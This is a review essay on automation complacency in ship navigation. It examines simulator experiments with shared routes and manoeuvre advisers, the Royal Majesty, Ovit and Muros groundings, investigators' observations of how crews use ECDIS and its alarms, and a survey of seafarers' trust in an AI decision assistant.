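With the routes on screen, navigators acted slightly earlier and passed slightly farther apart, but they broke the rules more often, with 11 breaches compared with two without the routes. Breaches rose from two to eight in the three scenarios that mainly involved crossing ships, and from none to three in the overtaking and meeting scenarios. None of the breaches led to a collision.

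In the crossing encounter, a shared route can mislead an officer even when the other ship's position is correct. Suppose the other ship's planned route includes a turn to the north in ten minutes. The software predicts that the two ships will then run parallel, nearly three miles apart, and an officer who relies on this prediction holds course. But the compass bearing is still steady at 045 degrees, so under the COLREGs there is a risk of collision and the officer must keep out of the way now. If the other ship turns late or doesn't turn at all, an officer who waited has lost half of the 20 minutes available.

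The researchers built one scenario, in the Dover Strait, around a similar trap. If every ship followed its route and speed, none would come too close, but relying on that could breach the COLREGs. Another scenario, south of the Isle of Wight, showed the benefit of sharing routes. The radar gave no sign of trouble, but the shared routes showed that all three ships would arrive at the same point.

A shared route also becomes wrong as soon as the ship leaves it, unless its officer updates the plan by hand, which the researchers consider unrealistic in ordinary traffic. Navigators in the experiment changed course to avoid one another, so some of the routes on their screens were probably out of date. The published results do not show whether this caused any of the breaches.

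The breach count needs some caution. The researchers counted any manoeuvre against the rules at 3.5 miles or less, with under 12 minutes to the closest approach, even if the officers had agreed on it by radio. They recorded the radio conversations but did not analyse them, so some of the 11 cases may have been agreed in this way. The three ships also shared the same traffic, so one navigator's manoeuvre could provoke another's. The increase is large enough to take seriously as a warning, but the researchers judged that they had too little data to test it statistically.

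The navigators' own assessments of the function were much more favourable. After using it, they reported in 68 of 71 cases that it had improved their situation awareness, and in 48 that they had based a decision on it. At the end of the day, 17 of the 24 considered the information trustworthy most of the time or always. Yet 14 thought there was a high or extremely high risk of over-reliance, and 17 expected officers to shift from radar and looking outside towards the chart display.

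### Advice that usually matched the navigator's plan

Wärtsilä's Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring recommends a course or speed. Katie Aylward's doctoral thesis at Chalmers, *Towards an understanding of the consequences of technology-driven decision support* (2022), includes a test of this system with 19 Swedish navigators. All were men, and they included officers, pilots, teachers and seven final-year students. Each did three scenarios of about 25 minutes with three ships and good visibility, some with the system and some without it. No one did the same scenario under both conditions.

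The researchers collected observations and group interviews, so the study has no passing distances or breach counts to compare with those for shared routes. The navigators mostly liked the adviser, found it easy to use, and valued a function that shows how a manoeuvre would play out. Most said they would want the adviser on a real ship, and some compared it to having a colleague on the bridge. They also called it a black box, wanted to know how it arrived at its suggestions, and worried that less careful officers would stop thinking for themselves.

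Participants' reactions depended on when the advice first disagreed with their own plan. If this happened early in a scenario, they criticised the system and quickly stopped using it, and some called it potentially dangerous. If the system had agreed with them at first, they were more tolerant of odd suggestions later. A run of agreement seems to have increased their trust in the system in less than half an hour, as the theory of complacency predicts. This is only an impression from interviews, though, and participants who tolerated an odd suggestion did not necessarily follow it.

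The study provides little evidence about verification because the adviser usually recommended what the navigators already had in mind. When it did not, there was no agreed correct answer, so it is unclear whether navigators who rejected the advice were right. For technical reasons, the adviser used AIS but not radar data. If a ship had broadcast a false AIS position, the advice would have been based on it, but the navigator could still have checked the radar. Altering one ship's broadcast could therefore have tested whether navigators catch wrong advice.

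### When the other ship does not behave as expected

Wärtsilä's system assumes that other ships will hold their course and speed, so its advice can become unsafe when one turns. Safety then depends heavily on how well the officer interprets the other ship's movements.

In *Navigator Responses to Safety Challenges in Autonomous Maritime Systems*, a thesis from the Arctic University of Norway in Tromsø, Baldvinsson (2025) put seven experienced navigators in close encounters with a ship that behaved abnormally. He recorded their manoeuvres and eye movements, asked them to rate their workload, and interviewed them afterwards. All seven thought the other ship was breaking the rules. They reported little trust in it and found it harder to judge what was happening, and they changed how they manoeuvred from one scenario to the next. One navigator called the other ship by radio, and the outcome seemed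 to affect how predictable he found the ship.

The study concerns trust in another ship, not in the navigator's own software, so it does not measure complacency. It suggests that experienced people notice obvious misbehaviour and become wary. The ship in the crossing encounter holds a steady course, so it would give them no such warning.

Eye tracking is a promising method, but these results are too fragile to rely on. The time navigators spent looking at the controls and instruments was related to how long they spent manoeuvring and how close they came to the other ship. They also reported less effort when they spent more time manoeuvring, but the correlation (−0.54) was only just significant. A correlation of that size would not be significant with one value for each of the seven navigators, so the analysis presumably combined several runs by the same navigator. Repeated runs by one person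 are not independent, and treating them as independent makes a result seem more certain than it is.

Eye tracking would have been more valuable at Newcastle. It could have shown whether people who ignored the alarm looked at the faulty heading display, the working compass or neither, and each case would need a different remedy.

### How far the results carry to a real watch

The exercises lasted only 20 or 30 minutes, and none of these participants had spent months using a system that never failed, which suggests that the experiments underestimate complacency. The Newcastle researchers add that people are more alert than usual in a simulator because they expect something to happen. By that reasoning, fewer than 30% of officers would notice the same compass fault at sea.

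Other features of the experiment made participants less likely to notice the fault than officers at sea would be. They knew that no one could drown, and some may have treated the workbook as an exam and given it priority. A simulated bridge also provides fewer physical cues. When a real ship turns 20 degrees, sunlight moves across the bridge, and the wind and the motion of the deck may change. Officers at sea may also have a lookout with them, while the Newcastle participants worked alone unless they asked for one. It isn't possible to tell which set of influences is stronger, so the 30% figure can't be used to estimate how often officers would notice a fault at sea.

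The comparisons within each experiment are more trustworthy than the overall rates. Everyone in the 2020 experiment faced the same artificial conditions, yet they responded very differently to an alarm that the instruments confirmed than to one that the instruments seemed to contradict. That contrast is the most useful result for anyone designing a check, although the faults also differed in speed and visibility.

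None of these experiments gave qualified officers manoeuvre advice that the researchers knew to be wrong, which is the situation the verification requirement is meant to address. The desk experiments did give wrong advice, but to students who had no second instrument to consult. A suitable test would give wrong advice to qualified officers who could check it against other instruments. They would keep a long watch with an adviser that was right every time until one ship broadcast a false position and the adviser recommended holding course. The radar and compass would still be correct. The researchers would record what each officer consulted before acting, and a group without the adviser would show how many officers would have avoided the ship unaided.

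This would require more people than most simulator studies have had. If 75% of officers avoided the ship without the adviser and 50% did so with it, an experiment would need about 58 officers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly four times as many qualified officers as took part at Newcastle in 2025, but recruiting that many is possible. The project that developed shared routes linked 12 ship simulators in seven European countries, and according to Aylward and colleagues, 512 professional mariners took part in its trials in 2017 and 2018.

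## Accident investigations

Unlike the simulator experiments, accident investigations can examine qualified officers who have used the same reliable equipment for years and face real consequences. In one well-documented case, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground in 1995 after its satellite receiver lost its signal and nobody noticed. Its officers checked their position many times in the day and a half before the grounding, but most of their checks relied on the faulty position. In some later groundings, the chart system could have warned the crew, but they had not used its warnings or had left them switched off.

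### The *Royal Majesty*, 9 and 10 June 1995

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June with 1,509 people on board. The navigator tested the equipment before departure and found it in order. At about 12:30 he compared the GPS position with one from Loran-C, an older system that used radio signals from stations on land, and the two agreed to within about a mile.

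At 12:52 the cable from the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver dated from a time when satellite coverage had gaps, so it had a fallback. It switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and speed. It chirped for one second and displayed two small codes, "SOL" and "DR", to show that it had no satellite position. It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to read that mark. They expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blanks, so the autopilot treated the estimates as real positions.

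The estimates did not account for wind or current. An east-northeasterly wind and the sea pushed the ship west-southwest at an average of about half a knot, while the bridge displays showed it on its planned track.

The ship was due to enter the traffic lanes to Boston on the evening of 10 June, at a point marked by a buoy. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar echo where he expected the buoy to be. He could not confirm it by eye because of glare from the setting sun, but he told the master that the ship had passed the buoy. The echo came from a different buoy, which marked a wreck well to the west.

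The second officer took over at 20:00. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights to port. He acknowledged both reports but did not act on them. The red lights were on radio towers on the island of Nantucket, about 30 miles from the traffic lanes and not normally visible from there. At 21:45 the master telephoned to ask whether he had seen the second buoy. He said he had, which was untrue. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that the radar might have missed the buoy.

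Shortly after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water ahead, and again the second officer took no action. Ten minutes later the ship veered sharply. The master ran to the bridge, switched on the second radar and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. At 22:25 the ship grounded on a shoal 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

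### Why the checks misled the officers

| Check | What happened | Why it did not reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly position on the paper chart | The officers plotted it throughout the voyage | They used the GPS position |
| Map on the radar screen | The officers and the master consulted it often | The GPS position determined where the map appeared |
| Position alarm | It stayed silent | It compared two estimates based on the same compass and speed data |
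| First buoy | The chief officer found an echo but did not identify the buoy by eye | Another buoy was in the expected place |
| Second buoy | The second officer did not see it but reported that he had | The master did not learn that it was missing |
| Loran-C | The officers' accounts differ | No one acted on the difference it should have shown |
| Depth alarm | It was set to 0 metres instead of the usual 3 | It could not sound |

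The master had ordered the hourly plots, and the officers must have made more than 30 of them after the cable failed. Each plot agreed with the radar map because both came from the same receiver, so the procedure could not catch this error. Anyone auditing the chart would still have found a complete record of the plots.

The position alarm had a similar flaw. The autopilot kept its own dead-reckoning estimate, and the alarm sounded if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. This worked well while the GPS was receiving satellite signals. Once the GPS had switched to dead reckoning, both estimates relied on the same compass and speed log, so they drifted from the true position together. The faulty compass at Newcastle misled people in much the same way.

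The first buoy was a wreck buoy 15 miles west-southwest of the one the chief officer was looking for. If the ship had drifted at a steady rate, it was by then also about 15 miles west-southwest of its GPS position. By coincidence, the echo therefore appeared on the radar map almost exactly where the right buoy should have been. He could still have told the buoys apart by their lights if he had been able to see them, since one flashed in groups of four and the other every 2.5 seconds.

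Only Loran-C could have given the officers an independent position at any hour. The Loran-C receiver was near the GPS set and showed the correct position when the ship grounded. The second officer said he did not use it to check the GPS. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two at 17:00 and 18:00, and that Loran-C had shown the ship about a mile southeast of the GPS position.

That testimony is hard to reconcile with the drift. If the drift was steady, the ship would have been about 14 miles off to the west-southwest by 17:00. The two longitudes would have differed by roughly 17 minutes of arc, which should be noticeable even without plotting. The NTSB found no evidence that Loran-C was malfunctioning and concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking. The chief officer may have misremembered, or glanced at the numbers and seen the agreement he expected.

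The NTSB also concluded that the accident might not have happened if the autopilot had compared the two receivers and sounded an alarm when they disagreed. A rough calculation supports this. GPS and Loran-C normally differed by up to a mile near Bermuda, so an alarm would have needed a limit of perhaps two miles to avoid sounding constantly. An error growing at half a knot would have reached that limit after about four hours, more than a day before the grounding.

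The crew normally set the depth alarm to zero in port to stop it sounding continuously, and nobody reset it after departure. At its usual setting, it might have alerted the second officer up to 40 minutes before the ship grounded.

### Over-reliance or a failure the crew could not see

The NTSB listed the officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge system first in its probable cause, followed by poor training by the company, deficiencies in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on several signs that the ship was off course. It suggested that the officers may have stopped seeing a need for a second source because the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. It also cited the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh.

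The report describes a "primary/backup inversion", a term from the aviation researchers Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry. The codes on the GPS receiver were the primary sign that it had lost the satellite signal, and the position alarm was a backup in case the officers overlooked them. The officers waited for the alarm instead of looking for the codes. This made the alarm their only protection, although it could not detect every failure that the codes would show.

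Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, retell the voyage as the crew experienced it. They ask why each action made sense at the time and distinguish information that was available from information that someone could realistically notice. The two codes were about one-sixth the size of the position figures and appeared on a 7.5 by 9 centimetre screen behind a curtain at the back of the bridge. An officer who went there to plot a position could read the figures without noticing the codes.

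The chirp came soon after departure, when the bridge was busy and noise could easily have drowned it out. The ship kept the heading and speed the officers expected, so they could not detect the problem from its behaviour either.

The crew's experience of earlier failures also misled them. In the past, when parts of the ship blocked the satellite signal, the radar map jumped about and the position alarm usually sounded. The company moved the antenna in February 1995, and the problem largely stopped. Lützhöft and Dekker argue that the officers had learned to treat a steady map as an accurate one. On this voyage the map was steady because dead reckoning produces a smooth track.

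This account explains the first day well, but most of it is compatible with the official findings. The NTSB criticised the size of the codes, the brief chirp, the location of the receiver and the lack of a connection to a louder alarm. It also concluded that the ship probably would not have grounded if the automation had been properly designed around its users. Lützhöft and Dekker are therefore somewhat unfair when they present the report as attributing the grounding mainly to the crew's lack of effort.

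Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* makes the opposite complaint, that the investigators focused on automation "to the virtual exclusion of basics". This is also hard to accept, because the NTSB found that both officers had neglected good watchkeeping practice near land.

The main disagreement is about the final evening. Lützhöft and Dekker argue that the crew did not overlook warnings, because nothing that happened seemed like a warning to them. The second officer believed that he was in the traffic lane and interpreted every report on that assumption. Lookouts report many things that turn out not to matter. Reducing the radar's range near shore, which kept Nantucket off his screen, was normal practice. He may have seen little difference between saying that the ship had passed the buoy and saying that it had passed the buoy's position.

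This plausibly describes what the second officer believed, but it does not excuse what he told the master. A buoy is a useful check because its position does not depend on the ship's GPS. He reported a buoy he had not seen, based on the GPS track, so his report gave the master no independent check. The master's standing orders also required the second officer to report the missing buoy, so he fell short of a standard that existed before anyone knew the outcome.

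His error was closer to automation bias than to complacency. He had the lookouts' reports and knew he had not seen the buoy, but gave this information little weight because it conflicted with the display. Requiring him to gather more information might not have helped unless the procedure also specified what to do when sources disagreed.

Length of experience with the system does not by itself explain the errors. The chief officer had spent 30 of the previous 36 months on the ship, long enough to develop trust through experience. The second officer had joined on 1 May and had kept watch alone for less than three weeks. Lützhöft and Dekker point out that he had seen everyone else, including the master, rely on the radar map. A new officer may therefore adopt a crew's habits before they have had time to form their own opinion of the equipment.

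The written procedures did little to ensure that officers cross-checked the ship's position. Lützhöft and Dekker found the instruction to do so in the STCW Convention and the autopilot's manual, but not in the master's bridge procedures or the company's circular on officers' duties.

### When crews leave the warnings unused

Unlike the crew of the *Royal Majesty*, who trusted a wrong position, the crew of the chemical tanker *Ovit* had the right position but followed a dangerous route. The ship ran aground on the Varne Bank in the Dover Strait on 18 September 2013. According to *Grounding of oil/chemical tanker Ovit*, from the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), an inexperienced and unsupervised junior officer had used ECDIS to plan a route directly over the bank.

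ECDIS can check a finished route for dangers, and this function would have caught the mistake. *The importance of ECDIS training and familiarisation*, from the Company of Master Mariners of Australia, recounts that the function identified several dangers on the route, including the risk of grounding on the Varne Bank. The officer had recently been trained on this ECDIS model, but instead of using the function he zoomed in on each leg of the route and looked for hazards by eye.

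The master and the officer of the watch could still have found the error, but the master did not check the plan before departure and, according to The Nautical Institute, the officer did not check it when his watch began. The officer then monitored the ship's position only against the planned track, which could show whether the ship was following the route but not whether the route was safe. He saw the navigational marks on the bank but did not act on them. He took 19 minutes to realise that the ship was aground.

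The ECDIS might have warned him as the ship approached the bank, but its safety settings were unsuitable and its audible alarm was not working. The MAIB summary describes the alarm as disabled, while the Company of Master Mariners of Australia calls it inoperative and adds that the crew had used the system in this state for a considerable time. Either way, the silence should not have reassured anyone, because the alarm could not have sounded.

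The bulk carrier *Muros* grounded on Haisborough Sand, off the east coast of England, after a late change of route. MAIB's *Grounding of bulk carrier Muros* says that the master told the officer of the watch to revise the route but did not see or approve the result. The officer checked it by eye on the ECDIS, but at an unsuitable scale. A chart at too small a scale can leave out detail that would show a route to be unsafe. The officer was probably also not very alert.

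The investigators found that the crew of the *Muros* had ignored, overlooked or disabled the ECDIS safeguards. The full report, as quoted by gCaptain (2017), includes procedural safeguards in this criticism. One of these was the master's approval, which is also a safeguard under the MASS Code, but the officer could put the new route into use without anyone else looking at it.

An ECDIS warning also depends on the limits the crew enter. *MV CSL Thames* (2022) gives the settings on a cargo ship that grounded in the Sound of Mull, Scotland. The ship's deepest draught, the distance from the waterline to the bottom of the hull, was 10.63 metres. The safety contour, the depth line that was supposed to trigger a warning, was set at 10 metres. Unless the tide added enough water, the ship could touch the bottom before it reached the line. An officer might reasonably have thought the alarm was protecting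 the ship, even though the warning could come too late to prevent a grounding.

The *Ovit* and *Muros* cases are not clear examples of automation complacency. Both watch officers relied too much on the route shown on the screen, but a person had drawn that route, and the crews made too little use of the automatic functions that might have found the mistake. An instruction to trust the system less would have addressed only part of the problem. On the *Ovit*, the planning officer needed to run the automatic check, and the watch officer needed to rely on the marks he could see through the window.

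InterManager quotes Steve Clinch, then MAIB's chief inspector, as saying crews could operate certified ECDIS units "with key safety features disabled or circumvented". The investigation into the *Muros* also concluded that the crew did not use ECDIS as regulators and manufacturers had envisaged. MAIB made no recommendations in that case, but started a study of how crews use the system in practice.

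### Watches that fail for other reasons

Sometimes no one checks the navigation because the officer is alone on the bridge and asleep. The *MV Kairit Final Safety Investigation Report* (2025), from Malta's Marine Safety Investigation Unit, describes a cargo ship that nearly grounded in Danish waters on 13 October 2024. The chief officer had taken over the watch at midnight. Some time after five in the morning, he sent the seaman on duty with him on a routine safety round of the ship, and then fell asleep in his seat.

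For several minutes, the track of a ship whose officer is asleep can look the same as that of a ship whose officer trusts the autopilot too much, but the remedies differ. Better procedures or training will not make a sleeping officer compare an AIS symbol with a radar echo, but a second person who stays on the bridge might wake the officer. The NTSB ruled out fatigue on the *Royal Majesty*, where the second officer had slept for about seven hours after his previous watch and had taken a two-hour nap. He also had two lookouts with him.

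Bridge staffing also came up after the container ship *Solong* hit the anchored tanker *Stena Immaculate* in the North Sea in March 2025. One of the *Solong*'s crew is missing, presumed dead. BBC's *'Radical rethink needed' over ship lookouts after North Sea crash* reports that, according to interim findings, neither ship had a dedicated lookout and visibility was patchy. The lack of a dedicated lookout may help explain why a crew saw a danger too late, but it does not by itself show that anyone was relying on automation.

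A lookout can only help if the officer listens. In MarineLink's *Tech Talk* (2026), the human factors consultant Douglas Owen says that a human lookout may step in when the officer is preoccupied. The *Royal Majesty*'s lookouts spoke up several times and were right each time, but they lacked either the authority or the confidence to insist.

### The UK investigators' statement on monitoring

Collisions such as the *Solong*'s led Andrew Moll, the UK's chief inspector of marine accidents, to write in MAIB's *Annual Report 2024* (July 2025) that "humans do not make good monitors" and will find other things to do if they have too little to occupy them. He sees a need to "radically rethink" the role of human watchkeepers in the digital age. Some equipment makers have used the same theme to promote digital watchkeepers.

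The statement carries weight because it comes from the head of an organisation that has examined many failed watches, but it is a judgement from experience, not the result of a study. The report cites four collisions in support. Investigators had attributed one, between the *Scot Carrier* and the *Karin Høj*, to poor watchkeeping. They had made only a preliminary assessment of another and were still investigating the remaining two, including the *Solong*'s.

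Moll's explanation, that people have too little to do, also differs from that of Parasuraman and Manzey, who blamed competing tasks. Both explanations can be true, since laboratory sessions are short and a watch lasts for hours. Someone who has watched an empty sea for three hours may start on paperwork or pick up a telephone, and then has a competing task.

The *Royal Majesty* fits Moll's account reasonably well. The weather was clear, the sea was calm, and the officers had little to do except monitor the system. The autopilot's makers had warned in their manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and they suggested automating the supervision as the next stage of development.

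In the same passage of its report, MAIB also notes that people can be reluctant to use functions that would alert them to a problem, as it and its Danish counterpart found in their joint study of ECDIS. Alarms cannot make up for poor monitoring if people turn them off. The investigators have not yet explained this reluctance and intend to examine it in future cases. Frequent false alarms are one possible reason, given how people responded to the drone aid that raised too many.

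### How far accident reports can be trusted as evidence

Accident reports can explain how a particular failure happened, but they are poor evidence of how common it is. Investigators examine only a small share of accidents, and they do not choose them at random. MAIB recorded 1,515 casualties and incidents in 2024 and started 15 investigations, about 1% of that total. Seven of the investigations involved deaths. Only four concerned a collision or grounding, and one of those was a collision between a yacht's tender and a small inflatable boat.

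The number of investigations also depends on staff and budgets. At the start of 2024, MAIB had 41 investigations under way, which it considered too many. It became more selective about new ones, and has since lost about 15% of its staff. The yearly number of reports that mention complacency is therefore a poor measure of whether officers are becoming more complacent.

Accident reports alone cannot show how often officers catch navigation errors, because investigators rarely see the cases in which checking worked. Suppose officers receive wrong position data 1,000 times in a year. They catch 950 of the errors, and five of the 50 they miss lead to accidents. If they caught only 500, but by luck only five of the missed errors led to accidents, investigators would still find five crews who failed to notice. The reports could look identical, although officers caught 95% of the errors in the first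 case and 50% in the second.

A missed check before an accident is also hard to interpret without knowing how often officers miss the same check on ordinary days. The *Royal Majesty*'s crew had normally used the GPS as the autopilot's source of position since the ship entered service in 1992. Relying on one source was probably just as common on voyages that ended safely. The practice was still dangerous, but the officers on this voyage may have been no more careless than usual.

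Hindsight makes missed signs look clearer than they were. Someone who knows that the ship was 17 miles off course can see at once what the red lights meant, but the second officer had to interpret them while believing he was somewhere else. Hindsight has little bearing on criticism of the failure to compare GPS with Loran-C, because using two sources was already established practice.

The investigators sometimes allowed for hindsight. At 20:42 a fishing boat radioed a "cruise boat" and gave a position close to where the *Royal Majesty* really was. The NTSB could not establish whether the second officer heard the call, but thought it reasonable that he did not respond. The call conveyed no urgency, and the position was about 17 miles from where he believed his ship to be, so the warning would have seemed to concern another ship.

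Another problem is that people apply the word "complacency" to very different failures. In the introduction to their simulator study, Chan and colleagues attribute the 2018 grounding of the *Priscilla* to automation complacency, fatigue, boredom, and failure to follow or use the aids on the bridge. These may all have contributed, but they are separate problems. A tired officer needs rest, while a bored one might need a different mix of tasks. An officer who ignores the aids is relying on automation too little, at least in that respect.

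Lack of knowledge can also look like complacency, as it may have in the Newcastle compass exercise. The NTSB quotes a study of 100 marine casualties in which inadequate knowledge of equipment contributed to 35. The most common problem was that officers misused their radar or did not use it.

The *Royal Majesty*, *Ovit* and *Muros* had conventional navigation equipment, so their accidents provide evidence about AI advice only by analogy. The analogy is closest for the *Royal Majesty*, whose autopilot, like the manoeuvre advice system in the crossing encounter, worked correctly, but from a false position. It is weaker in that the autopilot never recommended anything that an officer had to accept or reject. The officers monitored the ship's position over many hours, whereas an officer who receives manoeuvre advice has to judge a particular recommendation within minutes.

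After an accident involving AI navigation advice, investigators would probably find it hardest to establish what the officer had consulted before acting. On the *Royal Majesty*, an automatic logger recorded the time of the GPS failure to the nearest second. It then printed courses of 197 and 000 degrees for the rest of the voyage, although the ship was steering about 336. To find out what the officers had looked at during those hours, the NTSB had to rely largely on what they remembered and were willing to say.

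## Observation, interviews and surveys of working crews

After the *Muros* and similar groundings, accident investigators in Britain and Denmark wanted to know whether the crews in their reports were unusual. They went aboard ordinary ships and concluded that most users of the chart system disabled its alarms or ignored its alerts. Their findings cover voyages that ended safely, which accident reports leave out. The evidence on AI advice is thinner. Seafarers in Antwerp judged an assistant that was always right, and those in a Delft study watched an autonomous ship that always avoided the collision, so neither group had a chance to catch a recommendation that would have caused a collision.

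### Thirty-one ships in 2018

For the *Application and usability of ECDIS safety study* (2021), Britain's MAIB and its Danish counterpart, DMAIB, interviewed 155 ECDIS users. They also observed voyages in European waters on 31 ships of various types between February and July 2018. The full report, DMAIB's *ECDIS application and usability*, is mostly description and quotation. It explains why officers worked as they did but seldom gives the number who did so.

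In a joint statement in the Department for Transport's *MAIB and DMAIB Report* (2021), the heads of the two organisations said that frequent false alarms had eroded confidence and that "most operators disabled the alarms or ignored alerts". This is a summary judgement without a percentage, but it is fairly credible because officers have little reason to tell accident investigators that they silence safety alarms unless they do.

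### How officers checked the ship's position

The STCW Convention requires officers using ECDIS to check the ship's position by an independent means at appropriate intervals. *MGN 379 (M+F) Amendment 1*, guidance from the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, tells watchkeepers to cross-check positions by other methods, including non-electronic ones.

Users whose radar was connected to the chart system valued the radar overlay, which shows the radar picture on top of the chart. An officer can see that the satellite position is wrong when the radar echoes of the coast do not line up with the charted coastline. A second officer on a gas tanker called the overlay the most important thing for navigation, because it confirmed that ECDIS had the right position.

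Officers traditionally check the ship's position by taking bearings or ranges of objects ashore and plotting them as lines that cross where the ship is. This is simple with a pencil and a paper chart. On ECDIS, the officer has to enter the lines with a trackball and menus, which one cruise ship master called "a bit of a headache". The master doubted that such a system would motivate anyone to do it.

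Inspectors did not always accept the overlay, however. A car carrier's master said that inspectors in Australia expected to see positions plotted on the ECDIS. An officer could therefore use the overlay to make a quick, effective check every few minutes and still fail an inspection for lack of plotted positions. Critics of the overlay told the investigators that it does not count as fixing the position, that the picture is fuzzy, and that auditors cannot easily check whether officers have used it. The International Chamber of Shipping's guide promoted traditional fixing, while guidelines from INTERTANKO, the tanker owners' association, endorsed the overlay.

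Checks by other means seldom revealed a discrepancy, and some users had come to see them as counterproductive, particularly when they had to enter the lines by hand. According to DMAIB and MAIB, only users who had met errors in the chart data, or lost satellite positions without warning, fully appreciated the reason for checking. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention, but the investigators based their conclusion on conversations and did not compare how often users with and without such experiences checked.

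The investigators quote a 2018 inspector's note about a ship that sailed from Basra to Fujairah, the length of the Persian Gulf and out through the Strait of Hormuz, without plotting any visual or radar positions to verify the GPS. The inspector concluded that the crew had relied on GPS alone. That may be right, but the officers could also have checked the GPS with the radar overlay, which leaves no mark on the chart.

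### Radar, AIS and the crossing ship

The investigators found that all the users kept a lookout with AIS on the chart display, although nearly all regarded radar plotting as the main tool for avoiding collisions and some insisted that AIS had no place in it. Some officers seemed to take the passing distances AIS gave at face value. The investigators attributed this to the data usually being accurate and to users forgetting where it came from. A cruise ship officer said that "probably everyone uses AIS more than they should".

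In the crossing encounter, even without an AI adviser, such an officer would read a passing distance of 1.1 miles, based on the false AIS position, and check nothing else. The adviser would give its recommendation to an officer who already has this habit.

In an interview, a third officer on a container ship who used radar plotting as the main tool described being able to compare a ship's AIS symbol on the ECDIS with its radar target, a check that would reveal the error. The interview does not show how often the officer made this comparison, or whether a busy watch made any difference.

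### Alarms that officers learned to silence

The chart system's alarms sounded so often in narrow waters that many officers stopped treating them as informative. Some left the alarm limits unset. Others muted the sound, or disabled the sounder where the software did not allow muting. Others acknowledged each alarm without investigating it.

Silencing alarms is understandable in a buoyed channel in good visibility, with a pilot on board and everyone looking out of the window. The investigators found it harder to understand in coastal and open waters, where alarms are rarer and an officer alone on the bridge may need one. Perhaps crews silence the alarms for a harbour approach and do not restore them afterwards, as the *Royal Majesty*'s crew did with their depth alarm.

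The investigators also quote a 2019 survey, *Investigating the effects of bridge alarms*, in which 45% of respondents agreed that crews silenced alarms without investigating them. Agreement ranged from 41% of chief officers to 60% of third officers, usually the most junior watchkeepers. These figures measure how many respondents recognised the practice, not how often it happens. Third officers may silence more alarms than their seniors, or they may be more willing to admit it.

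Automatic route checks had a similar problem. They produced so many minor warnings that planners could easily miss an important one, which made the checks less valuable to many users. Some ignored or bypassed them and checked the route by eye. The *Ovit*'s planning officer did the same, so he was less unusual than the accident report alone might suggest.

Infomarine's *ECDIS knowledge gaps exposed*, a trade summary of 5,000 assessments of bridge teams, reports the opposite problem, that many teams relied too much on the automatic check and checked too little by eye. The two findings could describe different crews. The investigators met some officers who distrusted ECDIS and wanted to check it constantly, and others who used it with confidence.

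### Why practice departed from procedure

Lack of knowledge was part of the reason. Users handled the everyday functions confidently, but most struggled to explain safety settings, alerts and sensor errors. On bridges where ECDIS shared displays with other equipment, most understood only superficially how the instruments were connected. An officer who does not know which displays depend on the GPS may try to verify a position by comparing two that share the same error, as the *Royal Majesty*'s officers did.

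Few ECDIS users had trained for faults. Some ships held drills on ECDIS failures, but these tended to be discussions around a table because masters were reluctant to disconnect equipment such as the GPS.

Company procedures did not always help. Some companies prescribed fixed ECDIS settings, which made practice more consistent but discouraged officers from adjusting the alarms to the waters they were in. Officers also avoided changing settings because they feared they could not restore them. At one extreme, companies had simply carried over their paper-chart procedures. A minority, mostly cruise lines, had developed new practices, trained their officers in them and given route planning to someone more senior.

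The investigators argue that criticising officers for over-reliance is unlikely to work if the cause is the design of the system. Their evidence on position checks supports this, since users praised the check they could do at a glance and complained about the one that required a trackball. Bad design also explains why officers silenced alarms in harbour, but it only partly explains why the alarms stayed silenced in open water, because restoring them is also a matter of good watchkeeping.

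### Whether officers look at the screen or out of the window

Masters, managers and deep-sea pilots commonly complained that officers stared at the ECDIS instead of looking outside. One cruise ship master said officers could spend all day looking at the screen. But when investigators watched officers crossing the Bay of Biscay and other open areas, the officers did not often look at the ECDIS, even when they sat beside it, because the picture hardly changed. They concentrated on it when the situation became busier and the display filled up.

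Some officers admitted to looking at the screen too much. One third officer said that checking buoys on a long approach to port could become engrossing. Others thought that ECDIS gave them more time to look outside, because they no longer had to walk to the chart table to plot positions. One second officer reported looking at the ECDIS nearly all the time, but also looking out at least as much as with paper charts.

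The observations usefully correct the complaint but raise another concern. If officers turn to the screen as traffic builds up, they look outside least when traffic is heaviest. The investigators concluded that complex menus in busy surroundings could draw users' attention away from other sources of information. They do not report how long officers looked at each place, so the size of the effect is unknown. Eye-tracking glasses could measure this and show whether officers looked outside before or after deciding what to do.

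### The Antwerp survey

*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak and colleagues, 2026) reports an online survey of seafarers about an assistant that recommends manoeuvres. Researchers from the University of Antwerp and the Antwerp Maritime Academy ran the survey from December 2025 to mid-April 2026, with funding from Belgium's Royal Higher Institute for Defence. They recruited respondents through the academy, including students and alumni. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it. About half of those 66 were captains or officers of the watch, and half of those who gave their sea time had more than six years.

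In *From Sea to System*, Jirak, Maes and colleagues (2025) asked respondents to imagine that they were the master and that the officer of the watch had called them late to an unclear close encounter. Respondents saw chart and AIS images and wrote down what they noticed and what they would do. They then saw the same images with the output of a "maritime assistant", which gave a decision and scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it. The researchers planned this order to record each person's own judgement before the assistant gave its decision. A second scenario was more crowded, with four additional vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy.

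No working AI was involved. The researchers prepared the assistant's output to match the correct decision, so it was never wrong.

Respondents' trust in the assistant was moderate. On a five-point scale, they tended to disagree with statements that it was unreliable or deceptive (a median of 2), but were neutral about positive statements (a median of 3). Their trust was much the same after the crowded scenario as after the simple one. This stability is weak evidence of how errors affect trust, because nobody saw the assistant make one.

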